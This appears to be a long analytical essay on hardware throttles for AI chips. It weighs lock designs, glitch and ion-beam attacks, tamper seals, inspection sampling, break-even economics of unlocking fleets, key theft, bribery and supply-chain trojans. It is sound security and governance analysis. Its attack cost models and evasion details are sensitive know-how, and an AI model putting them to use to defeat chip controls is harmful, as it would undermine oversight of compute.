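The thousands of small locks that Petrie proposed in 2025 need no enclosure. Each lock is a security block that generates its own random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, and each operation reduces it by one. At zero, the block stops a small but essential piece of the chip's work, such as choosing whether a data packet goes left or right.

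Each block is small. Its signature checker has 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat every block without damaging the circuits around it. If each edit with a focused ion beam succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing N edits is

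pᴺ

With a 99.9% success rate for each edit and 10,000 blocks to edit, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive the whole process. At 99.99%, about 37% of chips would survive, but at one hour per edit, each chip would still take 417 days.

The layout determines whether an attacker must defeat every block. Petrie also writes that an attacker would need to disable "the majority" of blocks, which is a weaker requirement. If each block controls one computing unit, an attacker who unlocks 90% of them has most of a working chip and can avoid using the other units. Blocks on shared paths, which all data must cross, would be much harder to avoid. Petrie recommends checking the finished layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path.

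Using many blocks can also make an honest owner's chip more likely to fail. If a single faulty block can stop the chip, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure per block would disable about 1% of chips. Petrie expects the usual methods for preventing chip defects to control this risk.

### Whether the protections fit

Ansari writes that a budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once it has to cover glitch detectors, random masking and calculations whose timing does not depend on secret data. Ansari bases this on the space such protections take up in smartcards and payment terminals.

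Part of this objection doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, because masking and constant timing protect secrets and its public-key licence check has none. But glitch protection matters a great deal, and there is little room for it. The signature circuit uses 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors, which leaves 4,000 for the random number generator, the allowance counter, the logic that the block controls and all the defences. Petrie's list of countermeasures includes glitch detectors and duplicate counters.

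Glitches are especially dangerous here because successes could add up. The formula pᴺ assumes that one failure ruins the chip, which may be true of an ion beam but is usually not true of a glitch. Suppose each disturbance of the power supply gives every locked block a 1% chance of accepting a false licence, and unlocked blocks stay unlocked. About 1,000 attempts would then unlock all 10,000 blocks, only about ten times the average needed for a single block. Petrie's remedy is a detector in each block that cancels the block's allowance after a glitch. The security of the whole design may therefore depend on these detectors, for which Ansari thinks there is too little space.

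Larger blocks would solve this and take up a moderate amount of extra chip area. If the protections tripled each block's size, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100. At ten times the size, they would take up 5%, or the designer could use 1,000 blocks and stay at 0.5%. Ansari's objection gives good reason to doubt Petrie's estimate of the area, but it does not rule out the design.

### One weakness in every block

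Ten thousand identical blocks also share any mistake in their design. If one block accepts a certain malformed licence, they all will, and the attack costs almost nothing to repeat on other chips. If there is a 5% chance that the design contains such a flaw and that the attacker will find it, adding more copies of the block cannot bring the attacker's chance of success below 5%. The blocks also depend on the same signing key. A thief who took it from the regulator could license every chip that accepts it, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

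Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip so that they don't all share the same flaws. Some could use different signature methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a stored count of licences. That would protect against an attacker who can make the random number generators repeat numbers, but the count needs about 2,000 antifuses for five years of daily licences. A block could also share a secret key with the regulator, or compare parts of a long stored secret without any cryptography.

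These alternatives have their own weaknesses. A block with a secret key needs the side-channel protections that the main design avoids, and each block would need its own key. Checking several designs also takes longer than checking one. Variety is useful only if most of the chip stops when any one kind of block remains locked. If an attacker defeats nine kinds out of ten and the last controls only a tenth of the computing units, the throttle has largely failed.

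### Inspecting 300 chips

Tamper-evident hardware only has to leave a mark that an inspector can find later. Ansari considers this the right standard for defending against attackers with national laboratories, and compares it with nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency combines seals, cameras, records and visits.

The mark left by tampering has to be hard to repair or counterfeit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Material* (2026) describes a material for enclosures that turns black when exposed to air. It contains beads whose sizes, colours and positions form a unique pattern, so an owner could not simply replace a blackened enclosure with a new one. Sandia was still testing the material in extreme temperatures, which matters because AI chips run hot.

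Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some seals designed during the Cold War, but argue that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing would be difficult. Most data centres already have cameras that could help detect tampering, although an inspector would need control of the recordings.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If an owner has tampered with a share r of the chips, a random sample of n misses all of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be no more than 5%:

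n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

If 1% of chips have been tampered with, the required sample is 299 chips. This number hardly depends on the size of the data centre. It is 294 for a data centre with 10,000 chips and about 299 for one with a million.

| Share of chips with tampering | Sample if inspectors recognise every case | Sample if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
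| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Sampling works best against large-scale cheating. An owner who wanted to unlock most of a data centre with 10,000 chips would have to tamper with thousands of them, and a random sample of 29 would very probably include one. If only 1% of the chips had been tampered with, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. They could spread those checks over four visits a year, with 75 chips each, provided that the tampering remains visible and each sample is random.

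An honest owner could still fail the inspection. If 1% of untouched seals look broken, a sample of 299 would contain about three false alarms. Inspectors would need a more reliable second test before accusing anyone. Taking a chip apart to look for edited circuits might show whether someone had tampered with it, but at $30,000 per chip, doing this to all 299 would destroy about $9 million worth of hardware.

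The calculation also depends on inspectors having extensive access. They need a complete list of the chips and must choose the sample themselves. They must be able to stop a machine and open its rack, and they must arrive before the owner can swap or repair the chosen chips. The seal has to cover every part that an attack might touch. A seal on the chip alone would not reveal an interposer or glitching device that the owner had removed from the board before the visit.

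Regular reports from the chips could help inspectors decide where to look. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send frequent reports that its enclosure is intact, and that inspectors investigate any chip that misses one. An owner who had extracted the chip's key could forge these reports, so random visits would still be needed.

Inspection offers the least protection against smuggling, because a smuggled chip is in a building that the inspector doesn't know about or cannot enter. The chip's seal might deter a buyer who expects to be caught, but someone who has already bought a chip illegally has little reason to care whether the seal breaks.

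## What it costs to unlock a whole data centre

An attack that costs $20 million to develop is not worth using on one $30,000 chip, but spread over 10,000 chips, the development cost is $2,000 each. The cost of breaking a single chip is therefore a poor guide to whether an owner would unlock a data centre. On plausible figures, an attack that only needs work on the circuit board breaks even at about 1,500 chips, while one that needs laboratory work on every die may never break even. Bribing someone who can issue licences could be cheaper than either attack.

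### What carries over from one chip to the next

What an attacker learns about one chip also applies to identical chips, but attacks differ in how much work then remains.

| Attack | What carries over | What the attacker must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a signing key, or a secret that all the chips share | The key or secret itself | Loading a forged licence or firmware |
| Exploiting a flaw in the firmware or licence check | The exploit | Running a program on each chip |
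| Extracting a key that is unique to each chip | The method | The whole extraction |
| Glitching | The approximate timing and strength | A glitch at every start, or fitting a device that does it |
| Altering outside memory or storage | The interposer's design | Fitting an interposer to each machine |
| Editing the circuit | The location of the throttle and the steps of the edit | Opening, thinning and editing each die |

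Circuit editing requires more repeated work per chip than the other attacks. The attacker has to find the throttle only once, but editing the hundredth die takes almost as much time under the ion beam as editing the first, and the operator can still ruin the die.

Glitching takes much less work per chip. In the attack on AMD's server processors, each chip took about half an hour to prepare by hand, and the equipment then ran unattended until the attack succeeded. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need 5,000 hours of preparation, or two and a half years of work for one technician. A permanent implant, like those for games consoles, costs under $100 and would repeat the glitch at each start.

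The cost of interposers for a whole data centre depends on their purpose. An attacker who only needs to extract keys can move one board from server to server, but continuously falsifying a meter requires an interposer in every machine.

### The break-even fleet

Suppose an unthrottled chip is worth its price, P, and the throttle reduces this value by a share g, to (1 − g)P. The attack destroys a share f of the chips and unlocks the rest.

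Each chip that survives gains gP in value. Each chip that the attack destroys costs the owner the (1 − g)P that it was still worth. The average gain per chip is therefore

(1 − f)gP − f(1 − g)P = (g − f)P

The owner also pays a per-chip cost, v, and a fixed cost, F. The attack breaks even when the gains from n chips, after per-chip costs, equal the fixed cost:

n = F / ((g − f)P − v)

If (g − f)P is no larger than v, the owner gains nothing on any chip, so the owner cannot recover the fixed cost however large the fleet is.

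The three illustrative cases below all assume a chip price of $30,000 and a fixed cost of $20 million. The fixed cost would cover 20 specialists at $300,000 a year for two years ($12 million), 100 ruined chips ($3 million) and instruments ($5 million). The per-chip cost of $12,000 corresponds to 20 hours with a rented ion beam and its operator at $600 an hour.

| Illustrative case | Value withheld (g) | Chips destroyed (f) | Per-chip cost (v) | Average gain per chip after v | Break-even fleet |
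|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-level attack, moderate throttle | 50% | 2% | $1,000 | $13,400 | About 1,500 chips |
| Circuit edit, moderate throttle | 50% | 30% | $12,000 | −$6,000 | None |
| Circuit edit, severe throttle | 99% | 30% | $12,000 | $8,700 | About 2,300 chips |

Doubling the fixed cost only doubles the number of chips an owner needs to break even, so it would deter small owners, but large ones would still have a good reason to attack. The per-chip cost and the share of chips destroyed determine whether the attack can pay at all. In the second case, the owner would lose $6,000 on every chip even if someone else had developed the attack and shared it for free. A designer who wants to protect large data centres should therefore focus on making each additional chip slow and risky to unlock.

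The severe throttle makes the same circuit edit profitable because the owner gains more if the edit works and loses less if it ruins the chip. A chip that runs at 1% of its speed is worth only $300 to its owner. The licensing scheme that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance would create this incentive. If a mild throttle withheld only 10% of a chip's value, the board-level attack would not be profitable below about 14,000 chips, but a smuggled chip would keep 90% of its value without any attack.

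Microsoft reasoned similarly when it tried to make modifying an Xbox One cost more than ten games. The formula also includes the fixed cost, which matters less the more chips an owner has.

### Prices, delays and penalties

The assumed price of $30,000 may be low for newer chips. In July 2025, traders told Reuters that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost more than 3 million yuan in China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). At the exchange rate in that article, this is about $52,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server. At that price, the board-level attack and the circuit edit on the severe throttle would both break even at a little under 840 chips. The circuit edit on the moderate throttle would still lose money, because it is profitable only if chips cost more than $60,000 each.

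Delay makes an attack less profitable. If a chip loses its value steadily over three years and the attack takes two years to develop, each chip is worth only $10,000 when the attack is ready. The board-level attack would then need about 5,300 chips to break even, and the circuit edit would not pay even against the severe throttle. It is therefore more useful to a regulator for an attack to be slow to develop than expensive to develop.

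However, three years may be too short where replacements are scarce. The Chinese customers in BNN Bloomberg's article were paying to repair A100 chips about five years after that model went on sale. An owner who cannot legally buy a better chip may value an old one well above its usual resale price.

The main adversary in Petrie's 2025 design is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips are worth only $300 million, so a purely commercial attacker would not spend $1 billion on them. Using the formula with the other figures from the board-level case, an attacker with a fixed cost of $1 billion would have to unlock about 75,000 chips to break even. The largest firms could reach that number, since O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train a system. An attacker with fewer chips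 would need a military or political reason, or would have to sell the attack to other owners.

The formula leaves out the penalty for being caught. For an owner with 10,000 chips, the board-level attack yields $114 million after all costs. If inspectors discovered it immediately and confiscated every chip, the owner would lose an unlocked fleet worth $294 million. The attack would then lose money on average if the chance of discovery exceeded about 39%. Random inspections of a known data centre could easily exceed that chance if the owner had visibly tampered with most of the fleet.

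### Whether physical attacks scale

Ansari says physical attacks on individual dies do not scale, and calls editing or probing thousands of chips "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". Unlocking thousands of throttled chips would be the best test of this, but no such throttle is in use yet. However, Chinese firms already do other delicate work on Nvidia chips in large numbers.

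In 2023, factories in China began rebuilding Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming graphics cards for AI work. Workers moved the GPU and memory chips onto new circuit boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. The Financial Times found that one factory processed about 1,000 cards in November and about 4,000 in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The customers included small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled enough AI chips before the United States tightened its export controls that October. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a manufacturer that later did the same with the newer RTX 5090, using custom boards and factory automation.

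By July 2025, about a dozen small companies also offered to repair data-centre chips, mostly H100s, BNN Bloomberg reports. One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. Another said it could repair 200 a month, for about 10% of a chip's original price. These are the companies' own figures, and their owners spoke anonymously. Customers were evidently willing to pay for repairs, although Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted chips without its support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

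These prices suggest that the $1,000 per chip in the board-level case is somewhat low. At $2,800 per chip, the break-even fleet rises only from about 1,500 chips to about 1,700. A workshop that handled 500 chips a month would reach that number in under four months, and the chips could belong to different owners. Small owners who could never afford to develop an attack themselves could pay the workshop to carry it out.

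The factories also weaken the case for protecting the original board with epoxy and built-in capacitors, as Nvidia suggested for its Tegra X2, because they already move chips to new boards by the thousand. Throttled AI chips would be harder to move. Resistant epoxy would slow the work and probably ruin more chips, and a new board for an H100 would have to supply up to 700 watts. But even if the attack destroyed 10% of the chips instead of 2%, the owner in the board-level case would still break even at about 1,800 chips.

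None of this work altered the silicon, so it does not refute Ansari's claim about editing and probing. A laboratory that advertises repeating a proven edit on hundreds of chips is better evidence on that claim, though hundreds is still far from 10,000. At 20 hours per chip, editing 10,000 chips would take 200,000 hours, which would keep 23 ion-beam instruments running day and night for a year and cost $120 million. If the chips were severely throttled, the owner would still gain $67 million after paying for the work, provided they could find enough instruments and skilled operators. That would be difficult and hard to keep secret, but it is not economically implausible.

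Ansari's conclusion is much stronger if each chip needs many edits. If every die has 10,000 separate locks, as Petrie proposes, and each edit takes an hour, editing the same fleet would occupy more than 11,000 instruments for a year. Anyone who claims that circuit editing cannot scale should therefore specify a minimum number of edits per chip.

### A throttle that its maker switched off

An owner may not have to touch the hardware. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that halved its speed when it detected that the user was mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people earned by running long calculations. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers. A secure exchange between the card's chip, firmware and driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) was supposed to stop users from removing the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions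 on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

About a month after the launch, Nvidia released a test driver that removed the limit from the RTX 3060. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* explains that users only had to install it. In the formula, the fixed cost and the per-chip cost were both close to zero, so the attack was worthwhile even for someone with a single card.

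Much less was at stake with this throttle than would be with one on an AI chip, and Nvidia presumably tested it less. But the same mistake could happen with any throttle that the manufacturer can turn off with signed software. The manufacturer needs such software for testing, and a chip that accepts it once will accept a leaked copy. Designers could limit the damage by making each test version run only on chips with particular identity numbers.

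Ordinary firmware flaws are similar, except that someone has to find them. An update can fix a flaw in replaceable firmware, but the owner of a throttled chip has a strong incentive to refuse it. A regulator could withhold the next licence until the chip installs the update, but this fails if the flaw already lets the chip run without a licence.

### Stolen signing keys

In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US government panel, investigated the group and found that Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members and usually relied on simple methods, such as deceiving employees or buying stolen passwords. Several of the attackers the board studied were teenagers. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia released an update that removed the mining limit. When the threat failed, the group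 offered to sell a way round the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The board could not establish whether anyone paid.

The stolen data included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which a company uses to prove that software is its own. Criminals later used them to sign malware. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them for signing drivers, according to SecurityWeek. A GPU checks its firmware with separate keys, which neither the board nor SecurityWeek lists among the stolen material, so the breach did not give anyone control of Nvidia's chips. It does show that a small group with little money could obtain some of the leading AI chip company's signing material.

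The expired certificates also suggest a problem for throttles, because a stolen key remains dangerous until every device stops accepting it. Petrie would build the regulator's public key into the chip's circuits so that an owner could not replace it, but the regulator could not replace it either. If a thief obtained the matching private key, chips already sold would accept forged licences for as long as they worked.

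Petrie's remedy of using a different key for each batch of chips reduces the damage, but each key could still be very valuable. If one key unlocked a million moderately throttled $30,000 chips, it would be worth up to $15 billion to thieves. If those chips were divided into 100 batches, each key would unlock 10,000 chips and be worth up to $150 million. The regulator would also have to store the keys separately, since a thief who can copy one from a shared vault can probably copy them all.

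Protecting keys against theft makes them easier to lose. If an attacker or an accident destroyed every copy of a licence key, the chips that depend on it would stop working when their licences expired. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy to guard. Requiring several independent organisations to approve each licence makes the extra copies less risky, because a thief who obtains one organisation's key still cannot issue a licence.

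### Bribing the people who issue permission

The clearest evidence on the cost of corrupting a licence issuer comes from mobile phones. The American phone company AT&T used to subsidise phones and lock them to its network so that customers would keep paying for its service, but it could unlock a phone for a customer who was entitled to leave. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Muhammad Fahd began bribing employees at an AT&T call centre near Seattle in 2012 to unlock phones for people who were not entitled to have them unlocked.

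Over seven years, the scheme unlocked 1,900,033 phones and cost AT&T about $201 million, or about $106 per phone. The bribes came to more than $1 million, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. That is a little over 50 cents per phone. Fahd also had to pay a software developer, but no physical attack in the earlier sections costs nearly as little per device.

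AT&T introduced a stricter unlocking system in 2013. In response, Fahd paid the employees to install malware on the company's computers, some of which captured their colleagues' passwords. Fahd could then unlock phones from Pakistan. A rule requiring two employees to approve every licence might have failed too, since the malware could have supplied the second employee's password. This is a good reason for Petrie's several signers to be separate organisations with separate networks.

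Fahd received a 12-year prison sentence, but his scheme had lasted longer than an AI chip stays useful at the frontier. AI chips are also valuable enough to justify much larger bribes. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Lapsus$ offered insiders at phone companies up to $20,000 a week. Three years at that rate would cost about $3.1 million, while unlocking 10,000 chips with a moderate throttle would be worth $150 million.

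A licensing scheme for AI chips would have some advantages over AT&T's. An unlocked phone stays unlocked, but a chip on six-day licences needs a new licence about 61 times a year. Keeping 10,000 chips running for three years would take about 1.8 million improper licences, and an independent auditor could compare those issued with a list of approved owners. A corrupt employee would therefore be better off adding the chips to the approved list once and letting the system renew their licences automatically. To catch this, the auditor would need to check the list against sales records and, for a sample of chips, against the machines in the owner's building.

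## What national laboratories can do

A government can use every attack a firm can. It can also keep a team working in secret for years, protect it from prosecution, and interfere with the factories that make the chips. Public documents show that the United States has researched attacks on commercial security chips and that China has examined captured American equipment. Most of these documents are more than ten years old, and none describes an attack on an AI chip. A state's greatest advantage over a firm is probably its influence over manufacturing, because one change there could defeat the throttle on every chip in a production run.

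### American research on commercial chips

Some of the evidence comes from documents about the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, an annual conference on attacking secure devices. Edward Snowden leaked the documents, and journalists published them in 2015. CIO's *Snowden docs show CIA's attempts to defeat Apple device security* reports that a CIA unit sponsored the conference.

The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015) contains an abstract from the 2010 conference. The researchers had used published power-analysis methods on TPMs from five manufacturers and measured the electromagnetic signals of a TPM still on the motherboard. They also planned to present results from an unpublished attack that would reveal an RSA private key from a single trace by targeting the two-prime shortcut for signatures.

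Limiting how often a chip signs would do little to stop a single-trace attack, as with EUCLEAK. The abstract also suggests that government researchers had an easier method than Christopher Tarnovsky, who attacked a similar chip with needles and an ion beam and announced the result that same year.

But the abstract was written to advertise a talk, and it gives no success rates and does not name the chips. Press reports took it to mean that American intelligence could break BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, Schneier found the source document "much less definitive". The abstract is good evidence that a government team was attacking these chips and believed it had an unpublished method, but weak evidence of how well the method worked.

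The evidence on Apple's processors is weaker still. In 2011, according to CIO, researchers presented a way to extract a key from the A4 processor "noninvasively". The same key encrypted the firmware of several products, including the iPhone 4 and the first iPad, so extracting it once would have been useful against all of them. CIO writes only that the researchers tried to recover it. With the key, they could have read the firmware and looked for mistakes in it, but changing the firmware would still have required getting past a signature check.

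*iSpy CIA's hacking campaign vs Apple* (2015), which reposts reporting by The Intercept, describes a classified budget that listed $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012 for one project to defeat commercial security products. The project aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013, so one year's funding comes to $700,000 per product. A firm with $1 billion could outspend that project many times over, so money alone does not explain why a state would be harder to resist. The comparison is limited because this was one project among many, and its staff could presumably use equipment and intelligence that other budgets paid for. The budget also records only what the agency planned, and the project may have missed its target.

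### Equipment designed for capture

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American investigators examined the aircraft after its return. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* concluded that Chinese engineers had "thoroughly examined" one of its electronic devices.

This evidence is unusually direct because the investigators had the device itself. It shows that Chinese engineers took the opportunity seriously, but not whether they could analyse the silicon, and it is 25 years old. Much of the rest of the damage assessment rests on a deliberate assumption that China would exploit everything it had obtained. More recent signs of Chinese skill come from the laboratories that reconstruct chip circuits and the workshops that repair H100s, whose staff a government could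 hire.

Sixteen of the aircraft's cipher machines stayed on board. The crew erased their keys but did not destroy the machines. The investigators still rated the damage from lost cipher equipment as low, because its designers assume that an enemy will eventually capture it, and its security depends on a key that normally changes every day. The NSA replaced almost all the keys at risk within 15 hours. Replacing one worldwide GPS key took until 12 April, because it had 250,000 users.

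The designer of a throttle can copy only part of this approach. A regulator can stop trusting a stolen attestation key, much as the NSA replaced its keys. But unlike a captured cipher machine, an AI chip is still useful without a valid key once an attacker has removed its throttle, so the designer has to protect the chip as well as the key.

The Pentagon has tried to do this for its weapons since 1999. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive updated in 2020, covers both equipment that American forces use and equipment sold abroad. Officials must confirm that the protections are in place before export, and people outside the programme must evaluate them. The mission statement in AFA's *DoD Anti-Taper Executive Agent* (2024) includes stopping "the alteration of system capabilities". A throttled chip poses a similar problem, since its buyer, like a foreign government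 that buys a missile, can take it apart in private.

The directive's stated aim is to "prevent or delay" exploitation. Delay could be enough for a throttle too, but these documents set out policy and give no results. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 2004 that programme managers had struggled to apply the policy, partly because they could reach different conclusions about which technologies were critical. The programme is strong evidence that the Pentagon expects other states to take its equipment apart, but it provides little evidence of how long any particular protection would last.

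### What a state has that a firm lacks

A firm with $1 billion can buy ion beams, lasers and skilled staff, and can afford to ruin chips. A thousand AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million. A state could ruin more chips, but that would probably matter less than its other advantages.

Petrie suggests that a state may know of weaknesses in widely used signature methods that it has never disclosed. If these let it forge the regulator's signature, it would not need to open a chip. This is one reason Petrie would add some locks that use different cryptography, or none. A state may also have unpublished physical attacks, like the one the 2010 abstract described.

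A state can also start earlier by stealing the chip's design files. An intelligence agency that did so a year before launch could get a year more of frontier use from the chip than a firm that started at launch. The files would also save the agency much of the work of finding the throttle on the die.

A state also has legal advantages over a firm. A firm would have to rely on a few trusted employees, but a government can classify the project, punish anyone who talks about it, and order companies in its territory to help. It also doesn't have to fear confiscation by its own police. Other governments could still impose sanctions, so a state that belongs to an agreement may want secrecy as much as a firm does.

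### Changing the chip before it is sold

Every physical attack on a finished chip has some cost per chip, whereas a change to the design or manufacture has almost none because the factory copies it into every chip. Ansari therefore considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

The attacker could intervene at several stages. An employee or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks could weaken the throttle during design. Someone could alter the layout files on their way to the factory, or the masks the factory makes from them. A packaging plant could add or replace a part. A state doesn't need to own the factory to make such changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the files could alter them without the rest of the factory knowing, and normal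 production would then carry the change through.

States do not have equal access to these opportunities. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the manufacture of advanced processors. Their governments could pressure them directly, while China would need an agent, a hacked computer or a supplier it could influence. If an agreement limited both American and Chinese computing, China would have good reason to ask how it could know that American chips contained the throttle.

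Inspectors can check finished chips for changes by comparing them with the design. They grind or etch a chip down and photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, and software checks the images against the layout. Dorschel and colleagues studied a public set of such images from four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. The researchers who published the set in 2023 had swapped a few standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip, and tested whether software could find the swaps. The software missed some, all on the 28 nm chip.

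This could have been because the pictures of the smallest features were too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or because the cells themselves look too much alike. To find out which, Dorschel and colleagues combined many pictures of each type of cell, which removed much of the noise, and then compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections in cells of the same width that do different jobs. They found that the similarity came largely from the cells themselves, and that similar-looking pairs were most common at 28 nm.

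On all four chips, some pairs of cells were practically impossible to tell apart, and most of these pairs were opposites. An inverter, which turns 1 into 0, can look like a buffer, which passes the value on unchanged. A cell that holds a wire permanently at 0 can look like one that holds it at 1.

Swapping a cell for its opposite is a particular danger for a throttle because the throttle's final decision is a yes or no. Suppose a wire fixed at 0 makes the chip refuse an override meant for factory tests. An attacker could fix the wire at 1 by swapping one cell. The chip would still pass ordinary tests, check its licences and slow down when they expired, until its owner used the override. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated a comparable change in the design of a small open-source processor, where swapped cells gave a program privileges it should not have had. An inspector using images like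 those in the public set would not have seen the difference.

Their comparison method also improved detection, finding every exchange in the 2023 test and raising fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But a knowledgeable attacker would choose the exchanges that are hardest to see, which the earlier researchers had not done. A better remedy is to identify the confusable pairs in advance and avoid them in the design. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to add little area and slow the chip only slightly. A regulator could require it for the throttle and the circuits around it.

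Other changes would be harder to catch. An attacker with full control of a factory could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which changes how they behave but may leave no visible mark. Some kinds of microscopy can reveal this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole die. They conclude that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control of manufacturing. Their results stop at 28 nm, and AI chips use much finer processes. If the trend continues, inspection will be harder on an AI chip, although cell designs differ and four examples are too few to give an exact figure.

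The size of an AI chip also makes inspection harder. An H100 has the equivalent of about 20 billion gates. If the software wrongly flagged only one gate in a million, analysts would have to investigate 20,000 false alarms on each chip. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks contain about 90 million gates, which would produce about 90 false alarms at the same rate. Inspectors could examine those by hand, but if they checked only the blocks, they would miss a change elsewhere that let data bypass them. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that the complexity of large chips hinders both attackers and inspectors.

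Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample of chips. X-ray tomography builds a three-dimensional picture without cutting the chip open, so inspectors could in principle use it on chips that then go into service. Dorschel and colleagues write that detailed tomography has so far needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and that other non-destructive methods cannot show enough detail. Tomography therefore suits a state laboratory examining a few chips much better than a regulator checking thousands.

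Petrie proposes auditing the final design and imaging a random sample of manufactured chips. One good examination could find a change to the masks for the whole run, because every chip would contain it. But if the attacker arranged a special batch for its own data centres, a sample of everyone else's chips would miss it, so inspectors would have to take chips from the buyer they suspect. They would also need a trusted copy of the design, because if the change was made before the design was final, the images would match the altered design.

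In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed countermeasures from design through to manufacture, found that none was enough by itself, and recommended combining several. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design of their enclosure and its guarantee processor so that every government could audit it, and monitoring production partly through random inspections. Publication would also make attacks easier, but a state that had already stolen the files would gain nothing from it.

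### Minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings

Proposals differ in how much resistance they require of a throttle when the attacker is a state. The 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues distinguishes three settings by how much an attacker will spend and how much it fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme.

| Setting | The attacker | Example | What the throttle needs |
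|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to discovery | A company tempted to avoid a licence fee | Secure boot and a credible chance of inspection |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends a lot but wants to avoid being caught | A state that cheats on an agreement it has signed | Lasting marks of tampering and random inspection |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and doesn't mind discovery | A state that has renounced the agreement | Resistance to the attack itself |

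Under the scheme, a state is not always the hardest opponent, because one that wants to stay in an agreement may be easier to restrain than a smuggler in a country that inspectors cannot enter.

Petrie and colleagues (2024) set the most demanding goal: their enclosures, known as FlexHEG, should resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries", so that no government could secretly remove the rules or misuse them against another. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see international governance as the design's most distinctive use. But resistance to states is still a goal for research. Petrie and colleagues were uncertain what level of security is achievable, and said that this would decide where the enclosures are suitable.

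Petrie's later design, which uses many small locks, is mainly meant to resist a weaker attacker. In this covert setting, the attacker is a secret $1 billion project with no state behind it. Resisting a state that attacks openly is the "ambitious" case.

Ansari's standard for states, that an attack should leave evidence, works well when a state acts covertly. Evidence is much less useful against a state that acts openly, because that state has already announced what it is doing. In that case, Ansari's position depends on the claim that attacks on individual chips do not scale.

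Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, objects on different grounds. According to Ansari, Heim and two co-authors warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing differences in power. A perfectly secure throttle would make those problems worse, since nobody could escape a regulator that abused it. Heim's concern is therefore a reason to limit the purposes throttles serve, whether or not a laboratory can defeat them.

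All of them could accept seals and inspections for the first two settings. They disagree on the technical question of whether hardware should still resist attack once a state stops hiding its actions. An agreement could move from the covert setting to the open one in a day.

Suppose a state has 100,000 throttled chips. It develops an attack in secret on a few dozen that it has reported as broken. Inspectors find no tampering in its data centres because there is none. The state then renounces the agreement, the regulator stops issuing licences, and the chips slow down within days. How soon the state gets its computing back depends on the work per chip:

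- If each chip needs half an hour of work on its circuit board, as in the attack on AMD's servers, 500 technicians working 40 hours a week would finish in two and a half weeks.
- If each chip needs one 20-hour edit with an ion beam, 100 instruments running day and night would take more than two years.
- If each chip needs 10,000 one-hour edits, the same instruments would take more than a thousand years.
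- If the state compromised the design before manufacture, it could unlock all the chips almost at once.

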